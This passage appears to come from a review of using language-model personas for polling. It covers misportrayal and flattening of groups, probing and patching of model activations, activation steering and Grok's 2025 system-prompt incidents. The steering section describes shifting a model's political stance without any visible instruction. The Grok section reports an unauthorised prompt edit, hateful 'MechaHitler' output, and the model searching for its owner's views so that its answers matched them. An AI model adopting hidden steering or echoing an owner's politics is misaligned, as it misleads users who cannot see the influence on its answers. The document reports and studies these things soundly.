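| Person approves | 64 | 4 |
| Person does not approve | 26 | 106 |

Of these 200 people, 68 (34%) approve, compared with 90 of their twins (45%). The average difference is −11 points, so the corrected estimate is 46 − 11, or 35%, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points. The 200 interviews alone would give 34% with a margin of 6.6 points, and narrowing that to 5.3 would take about 100 more interviews. Using the twins therefore saves the pollster some money, but the estimate still depends on interviewing real people.

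This works because the people and their twins agree so often, with a correlation of 0.71. If the percentages were the same but the correlation were 0.20, as in Peng and colleagues' studies, the margin would be 8.6 points, and the pollster would have done better to ignore the twins. With a very large number of twins, the correction narrows the margin only if

correlation > (standard deviation of twins' answers) / (2 × standard deviation of human answers)

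When the twins' answers and the real people's answers vary equally, the correlation between them has to exceed 0.5 for the twins to make the estimate more precise. Statisticians can avoid losing precision by giving the twins' answers less weight when the correlation is low. The best weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation. For r = 0.20, the variance falls by 4%, so 200 interviews with the twins are about as precise as 208 without them.

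The correction also depends on whom the pollster interviews. If the 200 people who agree to talk differ from everyone else in ways that their twins don't reflect, the correction carries that difference into the estimate.

A pollster also can't measure the model's error once and use it to correct later estimates. Pew's twins overestimated Trump's approval by 9 points in January. Subtracting 9 from their April estimate of 46% gives 37%, the same as the actual figure in January, but by April the actual figure had fallen to 34%. Applying a correction to other questions is even riskier, since the same model was 12 points too high on support for the strikes on Iran and 21 points too low on face coverings. Each question needs its own interviews, conducted around the time the estimate refers to.

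Groups within the population also need their own interviews. Applying the overall correction of −12 points on the Iran strikes to each party would put support at −3% among Democrats and 81% among Republicans, but the real figures were 9% and 67%. A separate correction for a group that makes up an eighth of the population would be based on 25 of the 200 interviews, and a sample that size has a margin of error of about 20 points.

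Finally, rectification adjusts one average at a time and leaves the twins' individual answers unchanged. After correcting the average hours of sleep, the pollster would still have a sample in which nobody sleeps four hours a night, and any exaggerated correlations between questions would remain.

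## Comparisons with what group members write in their own words

In 2023, researchers told GPT-4 to write about immigration as a person with impaired vision. The answer mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which sounds like a sighted person imagining blindness. An opinion poll would have missed this resemblance because it would have recorded only whether the answer was for or against more immigration.

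This error is called misportrayal, which means describing a group as outsiders do rather than as its members describe themselves. It often occurs with flattening, which also appeared in the narrow spread of simulated poll answers.

### An early test for caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) looked for stereotypes in free text without using any human writing. They define a caricature as text that exaggerates what sets a persona apart, making the persona easy to recognise at the expense of the topic.

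They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, one of which was just "a person". For each persona, they trained a classifier to tell its texts from those of the plain person on the same topic. They then placed the texts on a scale that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona:

exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the position of the text being tested, s_topic is the position of the plain person's text on the same topic, and s_persona is the position of the persona's text when the prompt sets no topic. A score of 0 means the text reads like anyone's comment on the topic, and a score of 1 means it reads like what the persona writes when given no topic.

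In the interviews, the classifier recognised every persona more than 95% of the time. On the forum, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. For example, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity even when the topic was computers and electronics, while the persona described only as a person wrote about computers. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so pollsters who ask narrow questions should get less of it.

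A text with a low score can still contain stereotypes. The "woman" persona had one of the lowest scores, yet it praised a new vacuum cleaner when the prompt set no topic. The test also can't show how much exaggeration is too much, because real members of a group may mention their identity more often than the plain person does, and researchers can only find out by asking them.

### Members, outsiders and models

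Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) recruited 3,200 people in the United States for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members wrote as themselves and 100 outsiders wrote as if they were members. Four models from 2023 (Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) also answered each question 100 times per identity, after being told to speak from the perspective of a person with that identity living in America.

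One of the nine questions asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two asked about political issues, such as healthcare or gun regulation, on which the groups being compared disagree most. Three were short tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. The last three tested only how varied the models' answers were, so the researchers didn't compare those answers with human ones.

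For the other six, Wang and colleagues removed the words that named the identity and measured whether the models' texts were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. Of their six measures, two compared words and word pairs, two compared meaning, and two compared ratings of the answers on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons per question. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models' texts were significantly closer to the outsiders'.

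| Identity in the prompt | Life in America | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On politics, the models were also closer to outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. The researchers found no misportrayal on the short tasks. In those tasks, naming an identity barely changed people's or models' answers, presumably because judging a single offensive message leaves little room to express an identity.

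If the models had been equally close to both groups of people, only about one comparison in 40 would have come out this way by chance. However, the comparisons aren't independent, since they score the same texts in six ways, and the counts show which group the models were closer to but not by how much. For many identities, the members' and outsiders' texts did not differ significantly, and where the two are nearly the same, it matters little which one a model resembles more.

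Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that a language model had probably written 6 of the outsiders' answers about being nonbinary and 2 of the members'. For women, the figures were 8 for outsiders and 0 for members. These answers stayed in the data. Two of the six measures compare each model text with the closest human text, so a few machine-written answers among the outsiders' could noticeably bias those two measures towards a finding of misportrayal. They should affect the other four much less.

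In the ratings, outsiders made life sound harder for members of a racial group than members themselves did, and the models made it sound harder still. GPT-4 exaggerated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and women.

The evidence for flattening is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people on all the questions, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. This figure may slightly understate the models' variety, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', but the measures based on the texts also show less variety. When writing as a nonbinary person, the models often complained that others ignore their pronouns. The nonbinary participants had a wider range of experiences, and one used both "he" and "they".

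### Text about a group and text by its members

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to a gap in the training data, since online text rarely includes information about its author. When a phrase like "a blind person" appears, the text is usually about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. A prompt containing that phrase therefore makes the model draw on text about the group, whoever wrote it.

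A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose blind people write 1,000 of every 100,000 posts and mention blindness in 10% of them, while everyone else mentions it in 0.5% of theirs. That makes 100 posts on blindness by blind people and 495 by others, so only 17% of the posts that mention it come from members of the group. The other 900 posts by blind people, on topics such as football or immigration, don't identify their authors as blind. Those on immigration would be the best source for what blind people think about it, but the model cannot connect them with the phrase.

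If this explanation is right, misportrayal should be worst for groups that outsiders write about more than members do. The researchers think their results fit, because White people seldom mention their own race, while others often write about nonbinary and blind people. But they didn't count how many of the relevant texts outsiders had written, and they proposed these reasons after seeing which groups were misportrayed most.

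The researchers did test whether names are a better guide to members' texts than labels are, as they should be if an author's name often appears with their own writing, whatever it is about. They replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names for each of four combinations of race and gender. With names, the answers for Black men and Black women were often closer to what members wrote, though some were still closer to the outsiders' texts. Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women.

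This is the best evidence for the explanation, but eight names are a small sample. A name may also just keep the model from treating race as the subject of the answer. Names don't help some of the groups that most need a remedy, because a name doesn't show that someone is blind and seldom shows that they are nonbinary.

### Whether training favours the commonest answer

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict text. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log of the probability the model assigned to it, a measure called cross-entropy. They argue that this rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so less common answers disappear.

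That would be true if the model had to commit itself to one answer, but it assigns probabilities to all of them. Suppose 70% of a group's members answer A and 30% answer B, and the model gives A a probability of q. Its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The expected cross-entropy is 0.61 when q is 0.70 and rises to 1.39 when q exaggerates the majority to 0.99. It is lowest at exactly 0.70, so a perfectly calibrated predictor, sampled at temperature 1, would reproduce the 70/30 split. Cross-entropy alone therefore doesn't cause flattening, and the cause must be either how real models differ from this ideal or what people do with them afterwards.

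Limited data is one possible explanation. If one in 1,000 nonbinary writers holds a certain view and the training text includes 200 nonbinary writers, there is an 82% chance that the view never appears. Each rare view adds little to a group's variety, but together they can make up much of it. A model with few examples of a group may also rely on what it has learned about people in general. This loses differences within the group but doesn't necessarily make the answers more alike.

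A low temperature reduces variety. At 0.5, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16. But Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so a low temperature can't explain their results.

Post-training is a more likely cause. Training that rewards preferred answers does nothing to keep the less preferred ones at their natural frequency, and Wang and colleagues suspect it made the two GPT models' answers especially uniform. They included Wizard Vicuna because its developers had removed moralising responses from its training data, but its answers were still too uniform. All four models had been trained to follow instructions, though. Without a model that had only been pretrained, the experiment can't separate the effect of predicting text from that of post-training.

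*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on this point, since it studies styles of advice and not demographic groups. When people ask for advice, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct mostly replies in a single role, which the paper calls the "Healer", whereas human advisers take a wider range of roles. Further training on advice written by people widened the range in three model families, though they still didn't match the human mix. This kind of training normally uses cross-entropy, the loss that is supposed to cause flattening.

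The missing author labels could also contribute to flattening. A calibrated predictor's output is as varied as the text that goes with its prompt. If outsiders wrote most of that text and repeat the same few clichés, the output will be uniform even when every probability is correct. Nobody seems to have tested this, although researchers could do so with the outsiders' texts that Wang and colleagues collected.

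### Why a higher temperature helps so little

Too much probability on the most common words does not seem to fully explain the lost variety, because raising the temperature did not restore it. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.2 and 1.4 on GPT-4. The text matched human writing in its share of unusual words and word pairs only at 1.4, when it had turned into nonsense, and it was still less varied by the other three measures. Wizard Vicuna had the same problem at 1.8. A higher temperature raises the probability of every unlikely token, and far more of those tokens lead to mistakes than to unusual opinions.

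Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-4.1, write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. In five of the six, the stories about Black people were more alike than those about White people, and in five the stories about women were more alike than those about men. They then calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread across many tokens and low when one token has most of it.

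Narrower distributions don't appear to explain why some groups' stories were more uniform, because entropy wasn't consistently lower for those groups. It didn't differ by gender in any model, and the differences by race were small and inconsistent. A model can have many options for the next word and still tell the same story, because most of those options may be different ways of saying the same thing. This also helps explain why changing the temperature did not remove the gap between groups in an earlier study, *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025).

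These stories were about members of a group, not in their voice, and the experiment included no human texts. It shows why the model's stories about some groups are more uniform than its stories about others, or at least rules out one reason, but it doesn't show why the stories about every group are more uniform than what people write. The gap between groups may also depend on how researchers measure it. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the networks used to compare texts may introduce bias. It had GPT-4 give single words or short expressions instead, and found the effect to be brittle.

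### Other kinds of persona

People also use demographic personas just to get a wider range of ideas, for example when testing a product. Wang and colleagues compared demographic personas for this purpose with personas based on star signs, Myers-Briggs personality types, political leanings or a few random facts, such as owning a cat named George. The tasks were to reply to a friend who was moving to another planet, list the dangers of an app for renting personalities, and discuss chatbots in therapy.

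Demographic personas were not necessary for the widest range of answers in any model. Random facts usually produced the widest range, although one of the three measures is biased in their favor because the models tended to repeat the facts in their answers. A designer who wants more ideas can therefore leave race and gender out of the prompt, and avoid GPT-4's tendency to open with "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man. This solution doesn't work for a pollster who wants to know what blind people think, because a random fact, such as a cat's name, provides no information about their views.

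Longer descriptions may be more useful to pollsters. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaces demographic labels with detailed backstories and presents this as a response to Wang and colleagues' findings. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) is more sceptical of another method, which reweights a set of written personas to match the personality traits of real people worldwide. Reweighting brought the traits about 32% closer to the human distribution than the best earlier set, but the paper argues that it fixes neither misportrayal nor flattening. This seems right in principle, because matching the overall mix of personalities doesn't make each simulated person sound like a member of their group.

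### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' comparison using models from 2025 or 2026. They didn't release the participants' texts, which are sensitive, so testing a new model requires collecting human writing again. *Shachi* (2025) reproduced the caricature test, but with GPT-3.5, an older model than the one used in the original test.

Wang and colleagues expect both problems to persist as long as developers train models to predict online text. The missing author labels are a good reason to expect misportrayal to persist. Flattening is less certain to persist, because changes in post-training might reduce it.

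Several recent studies of free text suggest that newer models still differ from people in related ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that many different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. If so, a pollster would gain little variety by combining several models. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), simulated conversations contained significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than human ones. A poll could miss this, since simulated people may choose opposing answers and still never argue. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases in writing and editing and introduced others.

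The closest tests of insiders and outsiders use ratings. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), simulated Democrats and Republicans read a briefing, then answered questions about the parties. On questions about the opposing party, GPT-5.1's answers moved in the opposite direction from real people's, and on questions about the persona's own party, they moved too far. Gemini's answers were close to people's on the opposing party but moved in the wrong direction on the persona's own party. The paper concludes that GPT-5.1 follows a stereotype of hostility to the other party, while Gemini follows a stereotype of loyalty to one's own. If so, switching between these models would replace one stereotype with the other.

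*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked seven models to rate Straattaal, a way of speaking common among young people in Dutch cities, from an insider's or an outsider's perspective. The insider ratings were much more favourable, so the models distinguish between the two perspectives when the prompt names them. But when answering as insiders, all seven rated Straattaal above Standard Dutch, although people generally rate standard languages higher. Explicitly asking for the insider's view may therefore just produce a different exaggeration.

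## Measurements inside the model

When a model describes a group badly, its output doesn't show why. The training text may have contained too little about the group, or the model may have learned enough and failed to use it in its answers. A pollster would have to collect missing information as new data, usually by interviewing people, but might be able to recover unused information from the model itself.

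A model's outputs can't settle the matter, partly because they can conflict. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models answer for particular groups. On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the answer to which a model gave the highest stated percentage was different from the answer it was most likely to choose. Other researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. *Abstention geometry*, a forum post, gives a clear example of unused information. A simple formula could use the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B to tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

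This research needs direct access to a model's internal values, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. Nearly all of it uses open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Probes, attention heads and patching

While a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them per token in each layer. A linear probe is a formula that predicts something from them:

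prediction = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x's are the activations. The θ's are weights that researchers fit on examples with known answers, such as texts by authors whose political party they know. They then test the formula on examples left out of the fitting. The model's own weights do not change.

Researchers can probe a whole layer or a single attention head. Each layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights, and the layer adds their outputs to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head outputs 128 numbers. Information that is clear in one head's output can be hard to find in the total, which mixes the outputs of all the heads.

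An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it, because the probe may rely on parts of the activations that don't affect the output. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, one describing a Democrat and one a Republican, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and lets the model finish. If the answer moves towards the one given for the Democrat, the copied activations influence it. If it doesn't move, the information may still reach the answer by another route.

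### Opinions that a probe can read

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026), in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, trained probes to predict how 22 demographic groups answer survey questions. The probes' predictions matched the human answers 52–66% better than the models' own next-token probabilities did. The relevant information appeared quickly in the middle layers. The researchers trace the gap between the probes and the next-token probabilities to the unembedding, the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each token.

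PaperNotes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, an unofficial summary of the paper, gives more detail. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and the measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the group's real shares p and the predicted shares q:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

The divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction and rises steeply when a prediction is overconfident. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question. A model that puts 99% on the majority answer scores 1.18. Predicting 50/50 instead would lower its score to 0.02, a 98% reduction, without adding any information about the group. A reduction of 52–66% could therefore come largely from better calibration, or from learning how Americans in general answer.

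According to PaperNotes, retraining only the unembedding reduced Llama's divergence by 61.8% on two-option questions and 46.4% on three-option questions, nearly as much as the probes did. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the unembedding is itself a linear formula applied to the last layer's activations, and retraining it on survey answers is much like fitting a probe there. It does show that the information is still present at the last layer.

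Researchers can check how much of a probe's gain comes from information about the group by comparing the probe with a prediction that ignores the group. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, did this with Mistral-7B and Pew data. The 169 groups each combined two characteristics, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat. A probe on the 128 numbers from one attention head came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model did. For groups defined by age and party, the model's average error (in Wasserstein distance) was 0.300 and a probe's was 0.211, but averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question gave an error of 0.133.

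The probe was also poor at ranking groups on a given question, for example by how strongly they support stricter gun laws. The average correlation between its rankings and the real ones was between −0.05 and 0.07, depending on the kind of group, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. Even with the sampling noise in the surveys, a correlation above 0.8 was possible. The probe predicted how people in general answer a question better than the model did, but it was no better at predicting how answers differ between groups.

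Robbani's probe was trained on other groups' answers to the same questions it was tested on. Jahanparast and colleagues tested their probes on new questions, which is harder, so those probes may have captured more about the groups. Comparing their results with predictions that ignore the group, on the same new questions, would help to settle this.

### A map of the groups

Robbani also asked whether groups with similar opinions lie close together inside the model. For every pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their real answers, averaged over up to 300 questions, and the distance between the model's activations for short descriptions of the two groups. Robbani calls the model's arrangement of the groups faithful if the two sets of distances rise and fall together.

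With 1,024 heads to choose from, the best one could show a correlation as high as 0.34–0.46 even on random data. Robbani therefore chose heads using half the groups and scored them on the other half. The first column of figures shows the resulting correlations. The other two concern whether the model uses the information.

| Groups defined by | Match between the two sets of distances | Shift when the prompt names another group | p-value for patching layer 11 |
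|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.019 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.27 |

Part of the match comes from the wording of the prompts. Descriptions of neighbouring income brackets are worded similarly, and people in those brackets also have similar opinions. For one head that did well on all six kinds of group, controlling for similar wording lowered the correlation for education and income from 0.67 to 0.35. Race and religion did worst on almost every check, and the best head's correlation for them ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 depending on the wording of the description. The same pattern of strong and weak matches also appeared in Qwen3-8B.

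A good map of this kind can occur alongside poor rankings, because the distances are averages over hundreds of questions and have no direction. Suppose support for rent control is 30%, 40% and 70% in three groups. If the figures were 70%, 60% and 30% instead, the distances between the groups would be the same, but each group's majority would be on the opposite side. A model could therefore reproduce all the distances without having any information about which groups favour rent control.

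### Whether the answers depend on the group

The simplest test of whether the model uses the identity in its prompt does not require access to the activations. Robbani replaced the whole identity and measured how much closer the model's answer moved to the new group's real answer. The average shift was about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37, so changing the identity removed less than 2% of the error. On one question, people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers for them differed by only 1.7 points.

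Robbani then used patching to test where the identity has an effect, copying the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 from one group's prompt to another's at the token that names the identity. The clearest result was for race and ideology, where the patch reproduced 42% of the small effect of changing the whole prompt. Only this result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, although the model's map of these groups was one of the worst. For age and party, which had the best map, the evidence was only suggestive.

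A description of the group can therefore be readable in the activations, and the groups can even lie in roughly the right places, without much effect on the answers. The experiment covered only six kinds of group, too few to establish how map quality and use are related in general. Layers were also patched one at a time, which could miss information that several layers carry. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and nobody has yet repeated the patching on another model.

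The 2% figure also depends on how the model answers. Robbani mainly used Mistral-7B without post-training and took its opinions from the probabilities of the option letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such models respond little to the content of the options, so a persona can have little effect on their answers. The figure for the post-trained version was only slightly higher, at 3.9%, but a persona might affect free-text answers more. GPT-3 used the political details in Argyle and colleagues' backstories when it predicted votes.

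Other experiments found larger effects. Jahanparast and colleagues located features inside attention heads that respond to particular groups, and changing them changed how closely the outputs matched different groups. According to PaperNotes, switching these features from one group to another reproduced 44% of the effect of naming the other group in the prompt, on average, and over 90% when switching from the least to the most educated. These percentages are relative to the prompt's own effect, so switching the features could score 100% even if naming the group barely changed the answer or changed it in the wrong direction.

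Models' use of demographic information also varies by task. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that models infer users' demographics from hints in the conversation, and that this changes their advice on careers and activities. Commercial models refused to give career advice explicitly based on being a woman, but used the same characteristic when they had inferred it. A chatbot may therefore use group information when nobody asked it to, while models in simulated polls that depend on such information use too little of it.

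### Political ideology in attention heads

Researchers have studied the left-right divide more than any other group difference. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. For every attention head, they trained a linear probe to predict the politician's score on a standard liberal-conservative scale calculated from voting records. Predictions from the best heads, mostly in the middle layers, had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Non-linear probes did hardly any better.

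This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the two parties barely overlap on the scale. If the parties are equal in size, predicting scores from party alone already gives a correlation of about 0.87. News outlets, which have no voting records, provide stronger evidence. When Kim and colleagues asked for text in the style of various outlets, probes trained only on politicians predicted the outlets' political slant with a correlation of 0.80 in Llama 2. The activations must therefore reflect something more general than a list of politicians' scores.

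In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) compared what a model encodes with what it outputs, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When prompted for the author's party, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 64.4% of the time. A probe on its 18th layer scored 0.945 on a different measure, the chance that a random Republican's tweet gets a higher "Republican" score than a random Democrat's. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between the parties' scores suggests the probe would classify roughly 83% of tweets correctly if each party's scores follow a bell curve. This comparison still favours the probe, which learned from labelled tweets, while the model got no examples.

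### Shifting activations instead of changing the prompt

Once researchers have found such a direction, they can push the model along it, which is called activation steering. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) first picks the attention heads that best distinguish liberal from conservative text, then changes their output:

new output = old output + α × v

The vector v points from one kind of text towards the other, and α sets its strength. A prompt competes with the rest of the text for attention, but this vector is added directly to the activations, and a program can add it at every token so that its effect doesn't fade in a long essay. Researchers can also vary its strength smoothly or reverse it without changing the prompt, so someone reading the conversation would see no instruction.

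Tam tested this on 150 unfinished sentences. Llama completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage when steered to the left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered to the right. Because the input was identical each time, the experiment is evidence that steering caused the difference. It doesn't show that steering can produce opinions a prompt can't, since prompts can usually reverse a stance too.

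The push was imprecise. Llama's completions opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was pushed, and they included invented quotations from real politicians. The direction comes from politicians' tweets, so it may have pushed the model towards the style of political news as well as towards a party's views. Removing the partisan direction didn't reliably produce neutral text. Without it, one completion described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care" and another had a made-up byline, so some of the invention may be normal for a small model completing a sentence that reads like a headline.

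In a related paper, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) argues that post-training makes a model politically neutral by cutting the link between its partisan structure and its output, while leaving that structure in place. If so, a neutral default stance poorly predicts how the model will behave once something, such as cues about the user's politics, restores the link.

The effects of steering don't always carry over to another test or another model. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* used a vector that contrasts judging actions by rules with judging them by consequences. The vector shifted Mistral-7B's moral reasoning as intended but had no such effect on two political tests, and it didn't change Gemma-2-9B's moral reasoning. Steering can also make simulations of a group less accurate. When Robbani patched only the head with the generally faithful map, the answers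 for racial and religious groups moved away from those groups' real opinions.

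## Prompt steering in public chatbots and commercial polls

Researchers who test a model choose the prompt, but people who use a commercial chatbot or read a commercial poll usually see only the output. The company may change the prompt, the model and the surrounding software in the same week. The best-documented public case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), because in 2025 xAI published system prompts and twice publicly explained how instructions had gone wrong.

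### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok replies publicly to users who tag it in posts on the social network X. The same system prompt comes before every reply, so one edit affects all of them at once. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated threads. In an explanation reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement in IT-Online. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

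xAI disclosed neither the wording nor the name of the person responsible. When users asked Grok, it replied that its instructions were to treat the genocide as real and to mention it even when the question was about something else. This would explain the behaviour, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is an unreliable source on its own prompt, since language models often make things up. The company promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub.

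Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed the published prompt. Czopek (2025) reports a new instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The full sentence includes the condition "as long as they are well substantiated", according to the copy in a partisan blog post, AI Central's *How Grok was Freed*. Another instruction was to assume that some information from the media is biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The same day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

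xAI blamed a different set of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally brought back some discarded lines, which stayed in use for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt to see which ones produce the behaviour. It then blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

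None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or a political position. In its statement, xAI singled out the instruction about tone, which effectively made Grok match the thread it was replying to. Grok would sound like a chatty fan in a thread about football. If a thread already contained hate speech, Grok would be more likely to produce more of it, and its reply would then become part of the context for its next one. Someone who tested the three lines on a dozen neutral questions would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

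This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis without any prompting. The MS NOW opinion piece *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* dates an antisemitic reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood to the weekend, before the discarded lines came back, so that reply may have had more to do with the published changes. NBC News found that an earlier Grok reply on the subject had criticised "antisemitic myths", but one reply before a change and one after it are weak evidence of the change's effect, because Grok's answers to the same question vary.

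The programmer Simon Willison looked for the line about offending people in xAI's published history of Grok's prompts and found it missing. Outsiders therefore had an incomplete record of Grok's instructions, even after the company had promised to publish them.

### The New York Times test

In September 2025, *The New York Times* published a test of how system prompts affected Grok's answers to political questions. Its reporters took 41 questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and submitted them through Grok's API, the interface that programmers use. They added system prompts that xAI had used at different times. One example in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* is the question of whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose with the prompt from 16 May, but named the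 left with the prompt from 6 July, which encouraged politically incorrect claims.

By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about the government or the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes these findings from the newspaper, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports movement in both directions. The Decoder instead writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social issues, which is a different claim because an answer can lean left even after moving right.

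The shift to the left was probably not deliberate, since Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke". The instruction about politically incorrect claims doesn't mention abortion or taxes, so its effect on each topic depends on what the model associates with "politically incorrect". Ren and colleagues found the same kind of unrequested change when they altered one trait of a simulated person.

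Some of the movement may also be chance. If 35 answers were each equally likely to move left or right, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten. A count of 21 moves to the right and 14 to the left would therefore be weak evidence of an overall shift to the right, although it doesn't measure how far each answer moved. The division between economic and social questions is harder to attribute to chance.

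A comparison with a version of Grok for businesses provides better evidence that prompts caused the slant. This version, which the newspaper called "Unprompted Grok" because it ran without these instructions, answered the same questions much more neutrally, and its answers were similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

### Changes to the model and to what it reads

The newspaper's test isolates the effect of the prompt only if every prompt ran on the same model. On X, xAI changed both Grok's prompt and its model between 8 and 11 July, replacing Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July. According to The Decoder, Grok's answer about the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on 8 July to two by 11 July.

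In the most quoted example, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reports that Grok then answered "low fertility rates", which matches Musk's own view. This shows that a chatbot's owner can change its answer quickly, but not how xAI did it.

Web search adds another influence, because the pages a chatbot finds become part of its context. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of what happened when users asked Grok 4, "What do you think?" The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject to match the company's view. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

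A test of newer models in October 2026 suggests that search can affect political answers a great deal. Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University who also leads the design studio Convovo, used the models' APIs to ask whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races. He told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the Democrat in 97%. Parikh then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races, with the results that UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* gives:

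| Without web search | Democrat | Republican | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

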